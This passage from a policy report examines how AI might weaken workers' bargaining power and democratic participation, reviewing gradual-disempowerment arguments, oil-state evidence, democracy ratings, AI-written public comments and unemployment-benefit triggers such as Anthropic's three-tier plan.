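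Researchers could test this by comparing pay and contract terms before and after firms adopt AI, in jobs with high and low AI exposure and in places with weak and strong bargaining rights.

| Exposed workers under weak rights | Exposed workers under strong rights | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up with other workers | Keep up | AI has not yet reduced their leverage |
| Fall behind | Keep up | Employer power decides who loses |
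| Fall behind | Fall behind | AI reduces leverage even where the law is strong |

The last result would count against the institute's main remedy. Bivens and Zipperer said that if AI did devalue labour on an unprecedented scale, ownership of AI and of the businesses that profit from it would have to be redistributed.

So far the evidence looks most like the first row. The American payroll study and the Danish central bank's study both found little effect on pay, although Danish unions are far stronger than American ones. Neither study was designed to measure bargaining power, and both describe the pay of people who have jobs. An employer that can do without new recruits may be able to leave its existing staff's pay alone for years, and the staff's loss of leverage would appear only when their contract was next up for renewal.

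## Democracy: theories, expert ratings and records of participation

An employer that can manage without its workers has less reason to bargain with them. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis applies the same reasoning to governments and citizens. It holds that people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. A country could then keep its elections, courts and parliament while the public had less and less say in what happened. Existing measures of democracy would probably miss this, because their designers had a different danger in mind.

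### The argument, premise by premise

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well today but do not do so automatically. People steer them partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases. People also have influence because states and firms cannot yet run without them. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd.

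The next premise is that AI could take over most of this work without anyone planning the change. A ministry that automates its casework saves money, which makes ministries that keep their caseworkers look wasteful. Each replacement may be sensible, but it also removes a person who might have objected to a bad instruction.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that the state's incentives would shift. If ordinary people contributed less tax, the state would lose less by taking power away from them. Security forces equipped with AI could predict and prevent unrest. Citizens might find government decisions too complex to criticise, and officials might need more AI to review them.

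The last premise is that each weakened system weakens the others. Firms that grow rich through automation can spend the money lobbying for looser rules, which lets them automate further. People who lose their earnings can no longer afford to fund the parties, newspapers and unions that might resist. On this argument, the political system and the economy would fail together, leaving no healthy political system to repair an economy that had stopped serving people.

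Some of these premises are better supported than others. States have plainly depended on taxpayers and soldiers. The claim that AI will replace people almost everywhere is a forecast, and the studies of jobs have so far found less hiring of beginners rather than a fall in total employment. The conclusion depends most on the claim that governments look after people because they need them.

### Two economic accounts of the same danger

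Carvalho's essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) follows that claim to its worst case, which it presents as a small but serious risk. The essay has no formal model. It assumes that AI comes to match people at nearly all mental work and that robots can do the physical work. Elites once accepted public schools, health care and wider voting rights partly because they needed capable workers and feared strikes and revolts. AI and robots would remove both reasons.

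Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, employs people and pays several kinds of tax. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and run its household. The state would then have no sales or wages to tax, and the family would need no employees, whereas even a feudal lord depended on stewards, clerks and blacksmiths. Carvalho concludes that such families would have no material reason to pay for a universal basic income or to preserve democracy. This would hold even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because people who already had capital would be best able to use it.

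The history is the weakest part of Carvalho's argument. He relies on the theory that elites shared power to prevent revolution, but other economists think they extended the vote because they were competing with one another. If so, rival elites might still want the public's support after they stop needing its labour. Carvalho answers that AI could unite the elite around a common interest, but this is a further assumption.

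*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, using a formal model. In the model, either capital or labour can perform each task, and automation raises capital's share of income. Workers then decide whether to revolt. A worker who stays at home gets the wage w. A worker who joins incurs a cost c and receives a benefit b if the revolt succeeds, where b rises with the income of capital owners. The revolt succeeds if enough workers join to overcome the regime's strength, but each worker has only a rough estimate of that strength.

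A worker will join if the chance of success is greater than (w + c)/b. In games of this type, a revolt then overthrows any regime whose strength is below

1 − (w + c)/b.

A regime's strength is the fraction of potential rebels who would have to take part to overthrow it. With invented values of 2 for the wage, 1 for the cost and 6 for the benefit, the critical strength is 0.5. If automation lowers the wage to 1.4 and raises the benefit to 8, the critical strength rises to 0.7, so regimes with strengths between 0.5 and 0.7 that used to be safe are now in danger.

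In the model, a state that acts for capital owners can respond to the threat of revolt by limiting automation, by paying for public goods that workers would lose if they revolted, or by repression. The model assumes that repression costs a fixed share of output, while placating workers becomes more expensive as automation advances. Repression therefore becomes the cheaper choice, and it makes further automation safe for capital owners. The economy ends up with repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. In a version that starts with a democracy, the growth of capital eventually leads its owners to support a coup.

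Much depends on that cost being fixed, because repression would also become more expensive if every displaced worker required additional policing. Governments have responded in both ways in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexican authorities repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities found new ways to compensate coal miners after strikes in 1902 and 1943.

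The two accounts would look very different to an observer.

| | Owners fear the public | Owners no longer need the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest | Rises | May stay low |
| Spending on the public | Rises at first, then gives way to repression | Falls as elites lose interest in healthy, skilled workers |
| Spending on security | Rises | May fall if AI makes surveillance cheap |
| Most visible event | A coup or crackdown | Possibly none for many years |

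A monitor that tracked protests would have a chance of detecting the first process but would probably take the second for stability.

Owners might also have a selfish reason to keep the public solvent. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models how automation could hurt the owners of capital as well as workers, as the middle class shrinks and mass consumption becomes harder to sustain. A company that sells phones to millions of people needs customers with money, unlike Carvalho's self-sufficient family. Measuring how much the largest fortunes depend on mass markets would therefore help show which situation a country is in.

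### The evidence from oil states

No government yet depends on income from AI, but several depend on income from oil, which also brings in a lot of money with little labour. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. If governments serve people because they need their taxes and work, oil should make countries less democratic.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. It measured dependence on oil as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP, which in 1995 was 46 percent in Kuwait, 34 percent in Saudi Arabia and 13 percent in Norway. After accounting for influences such as income and religion, Ross found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but farm exports did not. That fits the disempowerment argument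 quite well, because farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to private sellers. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross estimated that oil states were 50 percent more likely than others to have authoritarian governments.

Ross examined three possible reasons why oil hinders democracy. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces demands for accountability. They can also pay for larger security forces. Growth based on oil may not bring the changes in education and work that tend to lead to democracy. Some specialists on the Middle East dispute the first explanation. Ross quotes John Waterbury's objection that heavy taxation there had provoked revolts but had not turned into pressure for democracy.

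Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that Ross's method mostly compared different countries. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so comparing it with Denmark may attribute to oil a difference that existed before it. Haber and Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past, using data on 168 countries from as early as 1800 to 2006. For some of the countries that relied most on resources, they also measured the share of government revenue from oil, gas and minerals. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested a small benefit to democracy.

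*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect had changed during the long period studied. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that after about 1980 oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democratic, even with Haber and Menaldo's data. This is a reasonable explanation for the conflicting findings, although splitting the data at a date chosen afterwards makes a chance result more likely.

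The safest conclusion is that oil money helps existing dictatorships survive. Ross's later survey of the research, summarised in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, also lists more durable authoritarian regimes among oil's effects. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, was a democracy when it found oil and remains one.

Irwin and colleagues, whose token tax was discussed earlier, nevertheless apply the comparison to AI. They argue that a state living on taxes from AI would lose its incentive to look after citizens, and that legislators should therefore pass such taxes early. They describe most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for the first two. Gulf governments have spent heavily on their citizens, and Ross gives that spending as one reason for the lack of pressure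 for democracy. A public that received generous payments but had little influence would fit the oil evidence better than a destitute one.

The comparison may also understate the danger. Oil replaces citizens as a source of revenue, but an oil state still needs officials, police and soldiers, and AI might replace them too. But unlike oil money, which often goes straight to the state, AI profits go first to private companies, which a government would have to tax and which would have the means to resist. A state that depends on a few firms may be the likelier result, and the oil data provide little evidence about such states.

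### Whether the vote is enough

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They are defending a proposal to let AI systems run a new kind of company with human owners against the possible criticism that such companies would speed up disempowerment. They say voters could ban AI from critical sectors, make a company's permitted size depend on its safety record, or tax its assets and share out the money.

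The history of pensions supports this objection. Most pensioners do no paid work and cannot go on strike, yet they have defended their benefits for decades, largely by voting. If governments served only the people they needed for production, we would expect pensions to have been among the first benefits they cut.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a vote works only if officials carry out the result and courts, police and soldiers enforce it against anyone who refuses. Pensioners can rely on the state because the people who staff it have parents and expect to grow old. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the vote is self-enforcing as long as powerful groups expect to lose more by ignoring a result than by accepting it. The need for citizens' labour would then be a quasi-parameter, and its decline would not show in the conduct of elections until somebody tried to ignore a result.

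Both sides could test their claims by looking at decisions in which voters wanted one thing and the largest owners of AI wanted another, and recording whether a law passed and whether officials enforced it. This is a better test than whether elections still take place, which can't settle the question. The results would still be hard to interpret, because organised business has often defeated popular proposals without help from AI. Voters' success rate would have to fall below its earlier level to suggest that AI had made a difference. The objection is also much stronger now than it would be later, because voters who wanted to regulate AI could do so while governments still depended on them.

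### How experts turn judgements into scores

The best-known democracy ratings come from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem sends detailed questions to several thousand experts around the world and usually aims for at least five answers to each question for each country and year. For example, it asks experts how far the government censors the media, and they choose an answer from a scale with a description of each level.

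Experts apply such scales differently, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. These estimates are based partly on ratings by experts who cover more than one country and partly on ratings of invented cases that many experts rate. The model produces a score with a margin of uncertainty.

V-Dem then combines the scores into an index of electoral democracy with five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, voting rights and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, and the other half is their product. If all five are 0.9, the average is 0.90, the product is 0.59 and the index is 0.75. If freedom of expression then falls to 0.5, the index falls to 0.56. Including the product means that one serious failure lowers the index a lot, which makes sense because an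 honest vote count means little if the opposition cannot campaign.

V-Dem's 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had been in the majority. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, scores 173 countries on representation, rights, the rule of law and participation. Its 2025 report found that 94 of them had declined on at least one measure over five years. IDEA takes many of its indicators from V-Dem, so the two reports are not independent evidence of a decline.

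Event databases add dates and details that yearly scores lack, so they can show which step came first. IDEA's Democracy Tracker publishes monthly reports on events such as a change to an election law or the arrest of a candidate. The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset collects similar events from country studies written by university students. However, these sources record only things that happen on a particular day, so they may miss a public's slow loss of influence.

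### Have the experts become gloomier?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned the reported decline in democracy. They collected facts that require less judgement than expert ratings do, such as whether governing parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. On average, these showed little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become stricter or more pessimistic as talk of democratic crisis spread. They did not deny that democracy had declined in particular countries.

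V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found little evidence that their experts had become harsher over time. They also argued that the factual measures leave out much of what modern leaders do to weaken democracy. For example, a president who controls the main television channels can win an honestly counted election without imprisoning any journalists.

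The factual measures are also noisy. Suppose 50 governments face national elections in a year, and 30 percent usually lose. Chance alone could move that figure to anything from 17 to 43 percent. Over ten years and 500 elections, the range narrows to between 26 and 34 percent, but that is too late for an early warning. The measure can show that experts have exaggerated a large worldwide change, but it would miss a modest one.

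AI could make both problems worse. Experts might lower their scores because they have read many warnings about AI and democracy. Governing parties could keep losing elections at the usual rate even if the winners had less and less control over what the state did.

That last possibility points to a limit of both kinds of measure, which were designed to detect leaders who undermine rules, for example by rigging a vote or packing a court. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay, argues that the greater danger is that governments and elites will gain power while depending less on everyone else. That could happen without any leader breaking a rule. All five components of V-Dem's electoral index could stay at 0.9 in a country with honest elections and a free press, even if automated agencies made most decisions and ministers no longer understood them well enough to change them.

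Some of V-Dem's other questions come closer, such as how widely leaders consult before major decisions and how active citizens' organisations are. Experts could lower those scores if consultation had become a formality, but only if they noticed. A problem has already begun to appear in the records of consultations themselves.

### When a letter no longer takes effort

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who opposed repeal had used simple software, years before ChatGPT, to submit more than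 7.7 million under invented names.

Identical or formulaic comments are fairly easy to find, but language models can write comments that are neither. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the federal website received. Weiss then told the officials, who removed them. He reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) that people who tried to tell the machine's comments from human ones did no better than chance.

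For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. Legislators answered about 17 percent of the human emails and 15 percent of the GPT-3 emails. The GPT-3 emails therefore took up officials' time at nearly the same rate, though a reply does not show that an email changed anyone's mind.

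In a more recent case, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the air-quality agency for Southern California had received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters, generated through a company that uses AI to run such campaigns. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5 in June 2025. It is unclear whether the comments changed the result, since businesses and some local governments also opposed the plan.

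Suppose an official holds a consultation to find out whether 200 or 20,000 people strongly object to a new road. If one objector in ten writes, the official will receive either 20 letters or 2,000 and can easily tell the two cases apart. Once a single campaigner can send 20,000 convincing letters for a few dollars, a large pile could arrive in either case. The official may then sensibly ignore the number of letters, in which case 2,000 real objectors who wrote would also lose their influence.

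This harms some consultations more than others. American agencies have to consider the significant points that commenters raise, and the merit of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Their main problems are the time it takes to read everything and the temptation to have AI do it. A petition that triggers a parliamentary debate at 100,000 signatures has no such protection, because only the number of signatures matters.

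A text that AI wrote can still express a real person's view. Someone who writes badly, or in a second language, may use a chatbot to make a complaint they would otherwise never have made. It is more useful to ask whether a comment expresses a real person's view than who wrote it. Carvalho recommends choosing some legislators by lot, which would avoid the problem because a campaign can't add members to a randomly chosen assembly, although it could still try to persuade the existing ones.

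### Damage from inside institutions

In Carvalho's account, AI changes the conditions around an institution. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, an essay posted on the research site SSRN, Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that using AI inside an institution is also destructive. They are concerned with the rule of law, universities and the free press. In their view, such institutions work through people who hold defined roles, argue with one another and answer for their decisions, which lets the institutions adapt without losing public trust.

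Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they describe three kinds of harm. AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over their work stop practising the skills they would need to check it. It cuts decision-making short by producing an answer before anyone has argued about what the aim should be. It also isolates people, who ask a machine what they would once have asked a colleague.

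The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The essay combines institutional theory with existing research and recent examples. It has no new data and does not compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. It also covers less of what AI might improve, such as a court's backlog of cases. But its first claim is easy to test. A tax office could regularly ask its staff to decide some cases without AI and check whether they get worse at it over the years.

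The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how the second kind of harm can happen. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which benefit claims to check, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk claims were not told why the system had chosen them. Harsh laws and officials' own conduct also did much of the damage. Journalists, members of parliament and the courts eventually exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021. Democratic accountability still worked, but years too late for many families.

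### What could be measured instead

Three measures would come closer than existing ratings to showing whether democratic rules still have their effect.

The simplest measure is a government's dependence on wage taxes, which the tax records discussed earlier show. A long decline would mean that the government had less to lose if people stopped working. But a government might deliberately move from taxing wages to taxing consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, and still depend on what people spend. A better measure would estimate how much revenue would remain if most households lost their earnings, counting the consumption tax they now pay. Even that would measure only the government's financial motive to look after its citizens. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of money from oil and gas without abandoning its citizens.

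Verified human participation is a more direct measure. An agency could ask a random sample of the people named on its comments whether they sent them. If 80 percent of 400 people said yes, the true share would probably lie between 76 and 84 percent. A falling share would show that the number of comments no longer reflected the number of people who care. The main difficulty is non-response, because a person who does not reply may be invented or just busy. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would give more reliable figures, but it would discourage people who lack documents or have reason to fear the government, and the lower turnout might look like apathy. A campaign could also pay real people to confirm comments they had never read.

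The third measure is whether officials can explain automated decisions. Asking them for a reason is not enough, since they can repeat a fluent explanation supplied by an AI system. As a harder test, an auditor could give officials real cases with one fact changed, such as the applicant's income, ask them to predict the new decisions, and count how often they match the system's. Human decisions are often inconsistent, so officials would do badly on some cases even without AI, and the audit needs a baseline from before automation. Officials might also do well because the system is simple, yet have no authority to overrule it, so the auditor should also record how often they reverse decisions they believe to be wrong, and whether the reversals stand.

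## Warning thresholds: when to act on uncertain signs

Suppose an audit finds that officials can predict fewer of their institution's automated decisions each year. The government must decide how far the figure may fall before it acts, and it will seldom be sure that the institution is failing. Reform after a false alarm wastes money, but waiting for certainty may let the damage become permanent. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm delay could do as well as on how good the indicator is.

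### What makes decay hard to reverse

The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) why switching away from an arrangement tends to get harder over time. People invest in setting it up, learn its rules, adapt to one another's choices and come to expect that it will last, and each of these makes the alternatives less attractive.

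His earlier book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) has an example. Britain's earnings-related state pension began in 1978, so by 1986, when Margaret Thatcher's government cut it, few people had built up large entitlements. American Social Security was by then half a century old, and moving it to private accounts would have forced one generation to pay for both its own retirement and the pensions of people who had already retired.

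Reduced hiring could similarly raise switching costs. Suppose a firm needs eight years to turn a beginner into a team leader and stopped recruiting beginners in 2024. It may not notice a shortage of team leaders until 2032, and the beginners it hires then will not be ready until 2040.

Repair also gets harder when the groups that would demand it grow weaker. The American welfare recipients' organisation went bankrupt in 1975, so it could not lobby over the 1996 welfare reform. Graduates who never get an office job are even harder to organise. They have no common employer and no union, and after a few years of working in a shop they may no longer think of themselves as out-of-work programmers.

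Governments can also lose the administrative capacity to carry out a repair. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's unemployment system still ran on it. In a policy framework on AI and work, Anthropic (2026) notes that many states still use such old systems, which took months to deliver the emergency benefits Congress had approved.

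These losses differ in how permanent they are. A state with enough money can replace its software in a few years. A disbanded movement may take decades to re-form, and a 35-year-old can't go back to the first job they missed at 22. An observer can track all three with ordinary records, such as the age of a benefit system, the membership of advocacy groups and the number of beginners in training.

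### The value of keeping options open

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

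Better indicators would ease this dilemma by showing harm earlier, but Collingridge had little faith in forecasting. He advised choosing policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had put a value on this kind of flexibility in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, which can't be undone, or preserve it and keep the option of developing it later. If better information is coming, preservation is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests.

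The same reasoning applies to administrative capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state could save 2 by closing an office that registers jobseekers who have no work record. There is a 20 percent chance that long waits for a first job will become common, in which case the office would be worth 8 after its running costs and nobody could rebuild it in time. If the state had to make a permanent choice today, it would close the office, because 20 percent of 8 is 1.6, which is less than 2. But if it can keep the office open for a year at a cost of 0.3, it will then know whether long waits will become common. It would gain 8 if they will and still save 1.7 if they won't, for an average of 2.96, compared with 2 from closing the office now.

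Arrow and Fisher's argument does not always favour early action, because a reform can also be irreversible. For example, a government that replaced its payroll tax with a tax on AI might find it politically impossible to restore the payroll tax if the labour share did not fall.

### What an alarm is worth

A second invented example shows how the harm from delay changes the threshold. Suppose 5 percent of institutions are decaying, and an indicator detects 80 percent of those but gives a false alarm for 20 percent of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 institutions, 40 decaying ones and 190 healthy ones would set off the alarm, so the chance of decay after an alarm is about 17 percent.

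Immediate reform costs 1 and is certain to work. If the government waits and the institution is decaying, the government either suffers an irreversible loss of 10 or repairs the damage later at a cost of 3.

| | Irreversible loss | Later repair possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting if decay is real | 10 | 3 |
| Chance of decay above which to act | 10% | 33% |
| Expected cost of waiting after the alarm | 1.7 | 0.5 |
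| Cost of acting now | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Act | Wait |

The same warning sign can justify reform in one case but not another, depending on the harm and expense of repairing the institution late. A government setting thresholds should therefore put as much effort into estimating that harm and expense as into improving its indicators.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If only 2 percent of institutions were decaying before any alarm, the chance of decay after an alarm would be 7.5 percent, which is too low to justify acting in either case. Nobody knows this starting percentage for welfare systems or labour law, because researchers have mostly studied institutions that failed. If reform worked only half the time, the threshold for the irreversible case would rise from 10 to 20 percent, and the government should again wait.

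Waiting for more evidence can also be the better choice, even when the possible loss is irreversible. Suppose a second, independent reading will arrive before the damage becomes permanent, and the government will reform only if that reading also raises an alarm. There is a 30 percent chance that it will then pay 1 for reform, and a 3.5 percent chance that it will miss a real case and lose 10. The expected cost of waiting is about 0.65, which is less than the cost of acting at once. Acting at once is better only if the damage has more than about a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent before the second reading arrives.

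Two alarms in a row would raise the chance of decay to 46 percent, enough to justify reform even if later repair is possible. But that figure holds only if the two indicators' errors are independent. Errors in junior vacancies and payroll hiring would be related, because the pandemic hiring boom inflated both.

Making reform cheaper also lowers the threshold. A step that costs 0.3 and prevents a repair costing 3 is worth taking if the chance of needing that repair is above 10 percent. Testing whether a benefit office could pay people without a work record might be such a step, while a permanent new benefit would probably need stronger evidence.

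### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

Some researchers hope to detect approaching failure from how a system fluctuates. Their method applies to systems with a tipping point, a threshold past which a small push causes a large change that sustains itself. Far from that point, the system recovers quickly from small disturbances. As it gets closer, the forces that pull it back weaken, so each disturbance lasts longer. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, and the system swings more widely.

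In the simplest model, a fixed share of this year's deviation from normal remains next year. After three years, about 13 percent of a disturbance remains if the share is 0.5, and 73 percent if it is 0.9. The variance, a measure of how widely the series swings, is proportional to 1/(1 − share²), so it is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5, even though the disturbances are no bigger.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). Pueblo farmers in what is now the southwestern United States repeatedly left their settlements and reorganised their society, often during droughts. Tree rings show when they cut their building timber, which gave the researchers a yearly measure of construction over several centuries. Before these transformations, construction took longer to return to normal after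 a disturbance. Other archaeological evidence points to growing violence as the transformations approached and, in some cases, growing inequality. The researchers concluded that a drought's effect may depend on how resilient a society has remained.

The study is good evidence that a society can show measurable signs of fragility before a crisis. But the researchers knew when each transformation had happened, so their results do not show how often someone watching at the time would have raised a false alarm.

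The method would also be difficult to apply to economic data, because most of the relevant series are short. With 20 yearly observations, a researcher who estimates the remaining share at 0.5 can be confident only that it lies between about 0.1 and 0.9, a range that includes both healthy and fragile systems. With 200 observations, the range narrows to between about 0.4 and 0.6. Monthly data would help less than one might expect, because twelve readings from one slow recession are not twelve separate tests of how fast an economy recovers. A long series may also span changes in rules or survey questions that could alter how much the series fluctuates.

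Some institutions would give no such signal. In the earlier bargaining example, the employer behaved identically each year until the bargain broke, so there were no fluctuations to measure. An institution can also become obsolete without a tipping point, as an unemployment fund would if a slightly smaller share of jobseekers qualified every year. Rising variance might be worth reporting as supporting evidence, but it is too unreliable to trigger a policy response by itself.

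### Extended Benefits: an American trigger in law since 1970

A trigger is a preset value of an indicator at which a policy response starts. The United States already has one for unemployment insurance. Since 1970, its Extended Benefits programme has offered extra weeks of payments in states with high unemployment. The trigger is based mainly on the insured unemployment rate, roughly the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers.

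According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026), every state must pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States can also choose to pay when the insured rate reaches 6 percent, regardless of its earlier level. Another optional trigger uses the total unemployment rate, which includes people who do not draw benefits. It starts payments at 6.5 percent and allows up to 20 weeks at 8 percent, as long as the rate is at least 110 percent of the rate in one of the previous two years.

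The 5 percent threshold is harder to reach than it appears. If half of all unemployed people draw benefits, an insured rate of 5 percent corresponds to total unemployment of about

5 ÷ 0.50 = 10 percent.

If only 27 percent draw benefits, as in 2024, it corresponds to

5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 18.5 percent.

These figures are approximate because the two rates have slightly different denominators. By the same arithmetic, Minnesota would need unemployment of about 8.5 percent, while Kentucky, where fewer than 9 percent of the unemployed draw benefits, would need more than 55 percent.

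In an ordinary recession the trigger works better than this suggests. Mass layoffs add many people who qualify for benefits, so the share of unemployed people who draw them rises. In 2020 all but one state began paying Extended Benefits. But if firms hire fewer beginners, the newly unemployed have no claims, and the share falls. The trigger is therefore least sensitive to the kind of damage that researchers have so far linked to AI. By June 2026 the insured rate was 1.1 percent, according to the US Department of Labor, and it would have to more than quadruple to reach the threshold. No state has paid Extended Benefits since April 2022.

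The comparison with past years also means that a lasting fall in the demand for labour would soon count as normal. Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate is 3 percent one year, 4 percent the next and then stays at 5 percent. In the third year it is 143 percent of the average of the previous two years, so benefits start. In the fourth it is only 111 percent, so they stop, although just as many people are out of work. The comparison does, however, keep the programme from running permanently in states where unemployment is always high.

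Extended Benefits payments can also end because people run out of regular benefits. In 1981 Congress raised the threshold from 4 to 5 percent and stopped counting people on Extended Benefits in the insured rate, so the rate now falls when long-term unemployed people move from regular to Extended Benefits. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how the programme shut down in those states after the pandemic began, while long-term unemployment was still high. When the programme shuts down, all payments stop at once, even for people who have weeks left.

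Total unemployment is a better basis for triggering extended benefits. The US Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that a trigger based on it would reach many more people who had used up their regular benefits. A US Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would change the rule to use total unemployment.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* proposes ending benefits only after unemployment has fallen and the share of prime-age adults with a job has risen. Benefits would therefore continue if unemployment fell only because people had given up looking for work. However, "prime age" normally means 25 to 54, so the second condition would leave out most new graduates.

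None of these changes would help the graduate directly, because Extended Benefits go only to people who have used up their regular benefits and worked the equivalent of at least 20 full-time weeks in their base period. The rules on who qualifies for a programme can be out of date, as can the trigger that decides when it pays.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic published a set of policies for the United States matched to levels of unemployment. It chose unemployment as the main trigger because the figure is familiar and published regularly.

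| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline, with workers changing jobs quickly | About 5% | Investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, wage insurance, simpler occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, training and job matching |
| 2. Recession-level disruption | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with an automatic national trigger, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or cannot find a first job |
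| 3. Transformative disruption | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use, public stakes in AI companies, more public spending on care and community work |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job. Anthropic cites encouraging American evidence for it and weaker results from Canada and Germany. At Tier 2 disruption levels, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives that make firms displace workers more slowly, provided they apply to every firm. In Tier 3, benefits would move towards a common minimum, because paying people in proportion to a wage they earned years ago becomes harder to justify. Anthropic presents the Tier 3 policies as candidates for research and does not yet advocate them.

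The monthly payment in Tier 2 would cover the jobless graduate, so its trigger matters. American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, and new benefit claims had just fallen to their lowest level since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Even if each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs had left one extra person unemployed, that would raise the rate by only 0.9 points in a labour force of about 170 million, so the graduate could wait a long time for the national rate to reach 10 percent.

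Anthropic recognises that the unemployment rate can miss a lot, and advises governments also to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. But it sets no thresholds for these measures and doesn't explain what should happen if, for example, the labour share fell for five years while unemployment stayed at 4 percent. The boundary of Tier 3 is also vague. Monthly unemployment peaked at 14.8 percent in April 2020, while estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent.

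Some responses take too long to work if governments wait for unemployment to rise. At 5 percent annual growth, $1,000 in an investment account becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,650 after twenty. Anthropic therefore wants to open the accounts before any disruption is visible. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) similarly cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want to start experimenting with such capital now because it would take decades to spread. The roadmap groups policies into overlapping phases without numerical triggers, which avoids false precision but leaves governments to guess which phase they are in.

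Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour. Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm if the fall is lasting, by tying income more tightly to jobs that are not coming back. Unemployment could reach 10 percent in either case, so a government would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether hiring recovers when the rest of the economy does.

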